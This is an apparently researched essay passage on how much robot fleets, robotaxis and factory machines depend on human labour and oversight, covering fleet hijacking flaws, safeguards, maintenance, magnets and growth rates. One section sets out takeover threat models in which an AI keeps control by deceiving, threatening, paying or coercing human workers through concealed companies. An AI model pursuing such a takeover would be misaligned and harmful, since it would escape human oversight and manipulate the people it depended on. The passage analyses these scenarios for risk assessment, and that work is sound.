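Ruter's 2025 tests in Oslo suggested that the bus maker Yutong had a similar power to stop its buses, but Yutong denied this. In response, Ruter planned stricter security requirements for new buses and firewalls to keep control local. It also began work on a way to delay incoming signals so that staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus. Authorities in Denmark and Britain looked into their own Yutong buses.

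Security flaws in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree could give an outsider control of their movement. In early 2025, two researchers reported that the Go1, an older robot dog, had an undocumented remote-access service. They identified about 1,900 robots that had connected to it. Unitree acknowledged the vulnerability and shut the service down.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed a separate flaw in Unitree's newer robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker could use it to take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers. There is no well-documented case of criminals using either flaw to direct a group of robots.

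The Unitree flaws are more relevant than the locked tractors to what an AI could do with machines, because a hijacked robot can still act. But the robots were spread among laboratories, companies and homes, in different rooms with different objects, so even an attacker who controlled them all would have found it hard to make them do useful work together.

### Safeguards

Signed updates block software from outsiders but, as with cars, someone who can use the maker's signing system can still get software accepted. To reduce that risk, a company can require two people in different departments to approve each release, and keep the signing key on a device that no single employee controls.

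Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The maker sends the update to a small group of machines first, watches for faults, and then sends it to more. If an update stops one machine in a thousand and the first group has 10,000 machines, about ten will fail, and the maker can cancel the rest of the release. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without staging the release, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

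Staged release works less well against deliberate misuse. Hidden instructions could stay inactive during the trial and take effect later, after every machine had received them. Whoever controls the release system could also skip the stages.

A local safety controller is a separate, simpler computer that can block or interrupt a command. It may stop a warehouse robot when a sensor detects an obstacle, or limit the speed and force of an arm near people. This protects against many harmful movements even if the central platform is under hostile control, as long as an update can't change the controller too. It doesn't protect against orders that look normal, so a controller that can prevent a robotaxi from hitting a wall wouldn't block a trip to an unusual destination.

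Local controllers can also make a fleet easier to halt. If a car stops whenever it loses its signal or receives an instruction it can't verify, an attacker can halt it just by interrupting the signal. A car that ignored these problems would be harder to stop but more dangerous. Making stops less disruptive would partly address this. Zhu argued after Wuhan that the cars should have pulled over instead of staying in moving lanes.

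Separate networks keep an intruder in one system from reaching another. A factory can keep its robots off the network that carries office email, and let updates through only when an engineer opens a connection. The supplier can't monitor or repair the robots remotely while that connection is closed. Permanent separation isn't practical for a robotaxi or a delivery drone, which needs new destinations all day.

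Physical stop buttons are the most dependable safeguard when someone is close enough to press one. On an industrial robot, the emergency button triggers a circuit that cuts power to the motors, whatever the task program is doing. The emergency button in a robotaxi may only call customer service. Passengers in Wuhan pressed theirs, and some waited a long time for help. Nobody can reach a button on a drone in flight, and one person can't press thousands of buttons in different cities at once.

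### Concentration and variety

A few companies, such as Amazon, DJI and Toyota, have central systems connected to very large numbers of machines. An attacker who broke into one of these systems could in principle affect more machines than all the world's robotaxi operators own combined.

However, company totals overstate how many robots a single login can control. Amazon's robots are spread over more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,000 per site, and are coordinated separately on each warehouse floor. The company doesn't disclose whether any one account can command them all. Large companies usually divide permissions between teams and regions, partly to limit the damage from mistakes.

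Factory robots are at the opposite extreme from centrally commanded fleets, because an AI might have to gain access to each plant's systems separately, and one building often has controllers from several makers. Having many separate owners probably protects these robots better than any one company's security does.

Differences between makers' protocols offer less protection than they used to. An engineer might need weeks to learn an unfamiliar command format, but AI models can read the documentation and write the connecting software much faster. Claude did something like this with a robot dog, and an AI assistant helped do it with a DJI vacuum cleaner. Passwords and keys are still a barrier after the AI has learned the format.

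Industry is also deliberately removing many of these differences. The German standard VDA 5050, for example, gives mobile robots from different makers a common format for orders, so a factory can run them all from one control system. Each order describes a route as a series of points and the actions to take at each. This helps factories avoid depending on one supplier, but it also means one compromised control system can command every robot on the site.

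Fleet platforms that look independent may share a supplier, since many rent computers from the same few cloud companies. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of online services and some household devices. A fault like that can disconnect machines made by many companies, but it doesn't let anyone control them. An AI could therefore stop machines across many fleets far more easily than it could get them to work together.

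## What the machines need from people

If people stopped tending them, most of today's automated machines would probably stop doing useful work within about a day. Motors and gearboxes would last for years, but every few hours someone has to do a small job such as plugging in a cable. Even with no fault or hostile command, a fleet can stop because nobody charges it, cleans it or clears a jam.

### How long each fleet would last

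The times below are rough estimates. They assume that everyone who works beside the machines or answers their requests leaves at once, while electricity and mobile networks keep working for the time being.

| Machine | First thing to fail | After how long | What would fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying drone | Empty tank or battery | About 10 minutes | Nozzles and rotors, within months |
| Amazon warehouse | Nobody to stow or pick | Minutes | Fallen products block the robots' lanes, within hours or days |
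| Factory arm | Jam or empty feeder | Minutes to hours | Cables and grease, after years |
| Humanoid | Battery | 2 to 5 hours | Hands and joints, perhaps within weeks |
| CNC machine loaded by a robot | Worn cutter, tangled chips or no more metal | 8 hours to 3 days | Coolant, within weeks |
| Diesel mining truck | Fuel | 12 to 24 hours | Tyres, after 6 to 12 months |
| Robotaxi | Battery or an unanswered request | About a day | Dirty sensors within days or weeks, tyres within months |
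| Docked inspection drone | Propeller or battery | Weeks to months | The dock itself |
| Mobile network | Failed equipment at a mast | Days to weeks | Spare parts, within months |

The robotaxi estimate comes from Waymo's figures for California. Each car there drove about 170 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026, and a full charge probably lasts around 200 miles. The cars also sent remote staff a request for help about once every 200 miles, so a typical car would need a charge and remote help at roughly the same time.

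An AI directing robotaxis would have less need to keep them clean than a taxi company does. A filthy seat drives passengers away but doesn't affect the steering, though mud on a camera can stop the car. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) describes what Waymo's depot workers have to remove from the cars, and in *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviews one of them.

The electricity supply also depends on people. Many mobile masts have backup batteries that last only a few hours. If grid operators and repair crews left too, most of the longer times in the table would shrink to days.

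### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

During a power cut in San Francisco, many machines needed people's help at the same moment. The power cut began at 1:09 p.m. after a substation fire and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still and blocked the street.

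Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area, an average of about two stoppages per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars.

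People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

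A shortage of remote staff may not fully explain the backlog. The number of busy employees is

busy staff = requests per minute × minutes per request

Crossing 7,000 signals in about ten hours means about 12 crossings a minute. Even if every crossing had led to a request that took a minute to handle, 12 people could have kept up on average. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 people on duty. But the requests came in bursts, a stuck car may have sent more than one, and Waymo sends each request only to staff certified to handle it.

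In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also make delays spiral. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Advice to the second car in a queue is useless until the first one moves, so answering requests in the wrong order wastes staff time.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Unlike Baidu after the Wuhan outage, Waymo has publicly explained what went wrong, but it wouldn't tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

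Waymo's cars needed rescuing again on 4 July 2026. Dozens got stuck in traffic after a San Francisco fireworks show, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor cited reports that the manual controls meant for emergency crews hadn't worked as designed, in a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

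Waymo seems to have planned better for a storm on 18 November. It reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused jams on flooded streets.

### How many people answer the cars

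In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). Keeping 70 seats filled day and night takes about 300 full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours and each worker covers about 40 of them. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000, but Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure.

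China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, though it has since loosened the rule. The ratio was a legal minimum, so it's weak evidence of how much help the cars needed.

In 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that seven American companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in. The California figure of one request per 200 miles fills part of that gap. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in February, so that rate would produce only about two requests a minute across its fleet. Seventy people seems far too many to handle so few requests, so the California figure probably leaves out some kinds of request.

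Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes remote workers' tasks, which range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A US-based team also deals with collisions and the police. The car can reject a suggested path, and most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. But Markey's report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote employee gave it wrong information.

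If a Waymo car loses its connection to remote staff, it can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. Aurora (2026) says that if remote staff didn't answer, its driverless trucks would also make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Losing remote staff therefore takes vehicles out of service gradually, as long as they can find somewhere to park.

An AI could take over much of this office work, which is mainly looking at camera images and choosing an answer. It would have more trouble replacing the staff on the ground. In its letter, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, and service workers who prepare cars for passengers. It describes the remote staff as a relatively small part of the workforce behind the fleet.

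### Wear and breakdowns

Factory arms need little maintenance. FANUC's manuals for many of its arms specify an inspection every 3,840 operating hours or once a year, and new gearbox grease every 11,520 hours or three years. About once a year, someone also has to replace the small battery that preserves the record of each joint's position while the power is off.

If an inspection takes half a day, inspecting 5 million robots once a year would require about 11,000 full-time workers worldwide. That is a small workforce for so many robots, but it doesn't include the people who clear jams and refill feeders.

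Makers describe breakdowns by the mean time between failures, M. The German maker KUKA has advertised 400,000 hours for one family of large arms, or about 46 years of continuous running. No arm has run for that long. The number describes how often failures occur across many arms during their normal working life. If failures are random, the chance that an arm fails within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/M)

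An arm with KUKA's reliability figure has about a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year of continuous work. But a line that has 100 such arms and stops whenever one fails will run for an average of 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, between stops. This calculation excludes grippers, cables and sensors, which usually fail sooner.

There seems to be no published figure for the number of technicians per warehouse robot. But Amazon plans to have 30 per cent more maintenance and engineering staff at its Shreveport site, which suggests that automation shifts some work from handling goods to looking after machines.

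There is even less data on humanoids. Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours on a battery, and the American maker Figure says its third model runs for about five. Figure also reported in November 2025 that its earlier robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, where the forearm was the part that failed most. It didn't publish how many repairs they needed, and no maker seems to publish a mean time between failures measured in daily use.

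The repair rate determines whether humanoids could ever look after each other. If each robot works for H hours between failures, and each repair takes R hours of another robot's time, then the share of the fleet needed for repairs is roughly

share = R / H

If each robot fails after 40 hours and another robot needs four hours to fix it, about a tenth of the fleet would be busy with repairs. If each failed every four hours, the whole fleet would spend all its time on repairs. This calculation leaves out the time broken robots spend waiting and assumes that the robots have the skill and spare parts to make the repairs.

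### Magnets and export controls

Many of those spare parts contain rare-earth magnets. Most robot joints use a compact electric motor with magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Miners dig up the ore, and a chemical plant separates the rare earths, which is difficult because they behave almost identically. Another plant turns them into metal and alloy, grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field and bakes it into a solid magnet. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnet keeps its strength when the motor gets hot.

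China dominates nearly every step. The International Energy Agency estimates that it does about 60 per cent of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91 per cent of the refining and 94 per cent of the production of these baked magnets. A magnet factory outside China may therefore still depend on Chinese metal.

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making one of its SUVs for a week, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. Exports recovered over the summer as Chinese officials granted more licences. China announced much wider controls that October. After talks with the United States, it suspended them for a year in November but kept the April rules in place.

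The controls did far more to slow production of new machines than to stop existing ones. Magnets don't get used up, and they can last for decades in a motor that stays cool. A robot fleet cut off from Chinese magnets could keep working for years, with slowly increasing joint failures, but its owner would struggle to add more robots.

Robots don't need a large share of the world's magnets either. If a humanoid contains 4 kg of magnets, the 750,000 that IDC expects makers to ship in 2030 would need 3,000 tonnes. The world already makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. The American company MP Materials plans to expand its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, starting around 2028. That would be enough for 2.5 million humanoids, but carmakers and armies want the same magnets.

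### How much repair is automated

Machines already do some of their own upkeep. CNC machines swap worn cutters for spares, docked drones recharge themselves, and automated stations change the batteries of electric mining trucks. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid can replace its own battery in about three minutes. In each case, engineers knew in advance which part would need changing and made it easy to remove.

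Unexpected repairs are much harder. A technician who finds a robot with a stiff elbow may have to take off a cover, notice a chafed cable, free a stuck screw and improvise a fix. AI can help with the diagnosis, because much of it is reading fault codes and sensor records. There seem to be no statistics on what share of repairs machines carry out from start to finish, but it's probably very small.

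Robot arms can do complicated repairs if a person controls them. At JET, a fusion experiment in England, operators used a pair of remote-controlled arms to replace thousands of tiles inside the reactor, where radiation kept people out. But the work took years of preparation, with special tools and rehearsals on a full-size copy. An AI that could use such arms as skilfully as the operators would still need someone to build a similar set-up for each kind of machine it repaired.

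### When AI could keep its own hardware running

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposes a strict test of AI's independence from people in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). The test is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build more of everything. Cotra thinks this could be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

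The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly over what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, so better AI could make the robot bodies that factories already produce much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and break too easily. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot with a worn elbow motor may have to go back to the factory. Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper for most jobs, with a person doing the last 1 per cent.

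Another dispute concerns workers' knowledge. Lee argues that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the textbooks, because much of what the workers know about particular machines isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this work while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip plants, where profits are large, than for their thousands of small suppliers.

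Recent evidence gives each of them some support. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would move him towards Cotra's view, and that number is now doubling about every six months. But he also wants to see cheap, reliable robots, and makers publish almost nothing about repairs. The growth is also weak evidence of reliability, because few humanoids yet do production work, where frequent breakdowns would be costly.

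Cotra also considers a possible route that avoids today's robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. If that is possible, we could infer little from the number of humanoid robots or the price of magnets about when AI could do without people. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks it could take decades to develop.

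### Paying, persuading or forcing people

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists ways an AI could get that help, including deception, threats and sincere promises of good treatment later. People recruited this way could rent property and servers in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to find out who was behind the work.

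The workers wouldn't need much training. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Waymo has already paid food couriers to close car doors, and participants at the March hearing discussed using such workers to help stalled cars. These tasks are simple, but they show how a company can get physical help at short notice without hiring a mechanic.

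Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee thinks the number would stay in that range even if AI made all the high-level decisions, because the jobs are so spread out. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't.

An AI would find it very hard to threaten tens of millions of people in thousands of places secretly, and it would need an army or police force to do so openly. Paying them would be much easier, since most already do this work for wages and have little reason to ask who ultimately directs their employer. An AI that controlled ordinary companies could rely on these workers as long as they were paid and nobody exposed it. If the pay stopped or the AI was exposed, workers could strike, banks could freeze accounts and governments could cut off power.

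Automation would weaken that protection well before it made people unnecessary. Cotra points out that an AI that needed only a few thousand people could rely on willing helpers or coerced workers.

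## How much work the machines do, and how fast they multiply compared with computing

Industrial robots do about as much work as 10 million full-time workers, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the world's workers. Adding the other fleets hardly changes that share. The number of industrial robots doubles about every eight years, while the computing power of the world's AI chips doubles in well under a year.

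### Ten million workers, very roughly

The estimate comes from a simple formula:

worker-equivalents = machines × (machine's yearly hours / worker's yearly hours) × hourly output relative to a worker

For industrial robots, this gives

5 million × (4,000 / 2,000) × 1 = 10 million

The 4,000 hours correspond to two shifts a day. FANUC's maintenance manuals offer some support for this figure, since they count 3,840 operating hours as a year's use. But that is a manufacturer's expectation, and nobody seems to have published an average for robots in real factories. A robot may also spend many of its operating hours waiting for a press to finish.

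The weakest assumption is that a robot produces as much per hour as a person. Amazon's stowing robots came close to doing so. A robot that loads a machine tool can't do much better than a person, because the machine tool sets the pace, but a spot-welding robot may replace several people with hand-held welding guns. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each robot added in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced national employment by about 3.3 jobs. Their figure includes effects on the wider economy, so it doesn't measure what the robot produces, but it suggests that two workers per robot may be too low.

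About 3.6 billion people are employed worldwide. UN News (2026) reports International Labour Organization figures of 186 million unemployed and an unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent, which imply a labour force of 3.8 billion, with 3.6 billion in work. The number of informal workers implies nearly the same total, since there are about 2.1 billion of them and the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts their share of employment at 57.9 per cent.

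| Assumption changed | Worker-equivalents | Share of world employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 0.28% |
| Robots last 15 years, so 5.6 million are in use | 11 million | 0.31% |
| Robots run 2,000 hours | 5 million | 0.14% |
| Robots run 6,000 hours | 15 million | 0.42% |
| Workers work 2,500 hours | 8 million | 0.22% |
| A robot produces half as much per hour as a worker | 5 million | 0.14% |
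| A robot produces three times as much | 30 million | 0.83% |
| All the low values, with robots lasting 10 years | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| All the high values | 50 million | 1.4% |

In the last row, the average robot would have to replace nine people, which is hard to believe, and the total would still be below 2 per cent of world employment. Robots do a larger share of factory work. The IFR's density figure implies about 330 million manufacturing workers, so 10 million worker-equivalents would be 3 per cent of them.

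### Adding the other fleets

| Fleet | Machines | Worker-equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | 10 million | Two shifts, equal output |
| Warehouse and other logistics robots | 1.5 million | 750,000 | Two shifts, a quarter of a worker's output |
| DJI's spraying drones | 600,000 | 17,000 to 1.7 million | See below |
| Driverless mining trucks | 7,800 | 23,000 | 6,000 hours, equal output |
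| Robotaxis | 11,000 | 22,000 | One robotaxi does the work of two drivers |
| Humanoids in factories and warehouses | 13,000 | 6,000 | One shift, half a worker's output |

These fleets bring the total to between 11 and 12.5 million, or 0.30 to 0.35 per cent of world employment. The quarter for logistics robots is a guess based on the fact that most of them only save people walking.

The range for spraying drones is wide because it depends on which worker the drone replaces. A Chinese farm drone treats about 700 hectares a year. If a person with a backpack sprayer covers one hectare a day and works 250 days a year, the drone does the work of almost three people. If the drone replaces a tractor that sprays 100 hectares a day, it saves only seven days of the driver's work a year. Drones have replaced both methods, so both comparisons are fair, but the labor saved differs by a factor of 100.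 Neither figure subtracts the work of the drone's own crew.

The table omits machine tools because the formula doesn't work for them. Nobody can cut hardened steel to a hundredth of a millimetre by hand, so a CNC mill can only be compared with a worker using an older machine. The number of CNC machines is also unknown.

The worker-equivalent is also a poor measure of physical power. Rio Tinto's ore trains carry some 28,000 tonnes each but replace only one driver at a time, so sixty of them running all year would come to about 260 worker-equivalents. The unit overstates the power of robot vacuum cleaners. If the 59 million consumer robots sold in 2024 and 2025 each saved half an hour of housework a week, they would add over 750,000 worker-equivalents, more than all the trains, trucks and taxis together.

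### Why this isn't a workforce

Machines that do the work of 10 million people are much less useful than 10 million workers, because people can change jobs. When American carmakers switched to tanks and aircraft in 1942, most of their workers could learn the new tasks in weeks. The welding robots in a modern car plant would need refitting before they could build tanks or aircraft.

The formula also counts a whole task as the robot's work even when a person fills the feeder and clears the jams, so the figure measures how much human work the robots replace while other people support them.

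### Doubling times

The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would double in 8.0 years (ln 2 / ln 1.09), which is close to the recent pace, as IFR notes that the number has more than doubled in seven years.

| Fleet | Growth | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 9% | 2025 | 8 years |
| Amazon's robots | 24% a year | 2022 to 2025 | just over 3 years |
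| Driverless mining trucks (GlobalData) | 48% | year to July 2026 | 21 months |
| DJI's spraying drones | 50% | 2025 | 20 months |
| Waymo's robotaxis | 33% | February to October 2026 | 19 months |
| WeRide's robotaxis | 26% | three months to October 2026 | 9 months |
| Humanoids | about 340% | 2026 | about 6 months |

Waymo plans to grow much faster than it has so far. To reach the target that DiMauro reports for the end of 2027, it would have to double its fleet about every six months.

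Humanoids have the most dramatic growth rate but affect the total least. Makers will have shipped about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third, which is growth of 340 per cent on 16,000. Factories will probably add about 440,000 industrial robots in the same year, after retirements. That is eight times as many machines, though it is growth of only 9 per cent on 5 million.

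If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, they would outnumber industrial robots by early 2030. IDC forecasts more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, which implies much slower growth, though that forecast may again prove too low. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year from 54,000 in 2026 to IDC's figure in 2030, makers will have shipped about 1.5 million humanoids in all by the end of that year, when factories will probably have over 7 million industrial robots.

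Shipment growth also doesn't measure how much work robots do after delivery. A robot that breaks in its first year, or is used that year only to perform at shop openings, counts the same as one that works every day.

### Computing grows faster

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

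By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the total doubles in less than eight months. Of these, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

More recent data show a slightly slower pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Like robot installations, this figure counts additions rather than the total, but when additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't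 statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about four H100-equivalents for every industrial robot in use. If computing grows 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026, there will be nine to 11 for each robot by the end of that year.

The main reason for the difference is money. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The IFR valued a recent year's industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. Including grippers, feeders and engineering may triple that figure, but spending on AI computing would still be about 20 times as large. The largest cloud companies increase their spending by about 70 per cent a year. Each dollar also buys about 30 per cent more computing than the year before, whereas robot arms improve much more slowly.

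Computing may not keep growing this fast, because spending can't grow by 70 per cent a year for long from a base of $1 trillion unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

### AI's output grows faster still

Better software lets the same chips run more AI agents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

Agents are also succeeding at more of the work they are given. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects from many industries. An agent must complete the whole project at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to that standard. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*,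 though some of the gain came from better tools around the models. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found a similar rise in its coding agents' performance on its own staff's research tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The share was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

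### Why the units don't match

It is tempting to put all these growth rates on one chart, but they measure different things.

H100-equivalents adjust for the power of each chip, while robot statistics count a tabletop arm and one that lifts a car body as one robot each. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent, but their total computing power doubled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses each chip's theoretical peak speed and doesn't subtract retired chips, whereas the IFR removes every robot from its count after 12 years.

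The Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's figures are success rates, which can't exceed 100 per cent. The index's best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but it is now too high to triple. A success rate also measures what kinds of work AI can do, rather than how much of it AI does. Once a model can complete a kind of project, its owner can run as many copies as the chips allow, whereas each extra robot job needs another robot. The nearest physical counterpart to the index is therefore a test of how many manual tasks a robot can finish, such as RoboWorld, where the newest language models completed none of the 25 realistic tasks.

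Hours of AI work have the same weakness as the 4,000 hours in the robot estimate. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much science. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

These measures support the weaker conclusion that AI's ability to plan physical work is growing much faster than the number of machines that could carry it out.

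### The case for a fast build-up

Some researchers expect that gap to close quickly, because better AI could build the machines. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages in *The industrial explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, initially doubling about once a year. In the third, tiny machines do the building.

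Forethought also expects growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings. The total time is then

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2n years

The number of robots would become infinite after two years if n is 1, and after ten if n is 5. Some physical limit would stop the growth first, but the timing depends heavily on n, which nobody knows well. One reader argues in a comment on the post that its historical learning rates describe human engineers, and that a superintelligence might learn faster.

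Another reader thinks the shortest doubling times are too optimistic for a solar-powered factory, because it has to collect enough energy to build its copy. If all the energy goes into copying, the doubling time is ln 2 multiplied by the time the panels take to generate the energy used to build the whole factory. Solar panels usually generate the energy used to make them in about a year. If the robots and buildings took as much energy to make as the panels, generating the total would take two years and the factory would double every 17 months. This rules out doubling within weeks but is within a few months of Forethought's estimate for the first robot factories.

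Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar speed from economic statistics. Damon Binder is a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He uses the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment they own. A simplified form of the calculation is

x = Ax + (d + g)Bx

Here x is each industry's output, A is the materials and services used up per unit of output, B is the equipment and buildings needed per unit, d is the rate at which they wear out, and g is the growth rate. The economy grows fastest when it reinvests everything and its industries expand at the same rate. Binder finds that if robots replaced workers, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely slow this growth. If the owners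 reinvested only half the output, output would double every 20 months.

Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and a new factory is of little use without workers. Binder argues that robots would remove that limit.

If AI that can do any human job arrived today, he expects that overall production would take several years to double, because there are few suitable robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Thirty million robots that matched human workers and never stopped would equal about 130 million workers, still less than 4 per cent of world employment.

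Car plants could provide many of those robots, since humanoids use similar materials and parts. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, each weighing roughly 1.5 tonnes. By weight, 1 per cent of that material would be enough for over 20 million 60 kg humanoids a year. That estimate is generous, because each humanoid also needs dozens of motorised joints. Twenty million humanoids with 4 kg of magnets each would need 80,000 tonnes of magnets, about two fifths of current world production. Converting the plants would also take time, even in an emergency. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 but did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944.

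AI could shorten the design work. Anthropic reports that its latest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. But a new gearbox still has to run for thousands of hours before anyone knows how long it lasts, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that test much.

The fast case depends on AI that can do physical work about as well as people. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that remotely controlled machines have long shown what robots can do under skilled control. An AI that can do every remote job looks more plausible than it did a year ago, now that AI completes two fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. The evidence from robots is weaker. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even at half a person's speed and 4,000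 hours a year, it would take six months. Unitree already sells a small humanoid for about $13,500, yet only 13 per cent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing. At these prices, the most likely explanation is that they can't yet do most of the work.

Binder argues that even if robots never mastered one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could take it over. This works for loading boxes, but less well for maintaining chip-making equipment, which takes years to learn.

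### The case for a slow one

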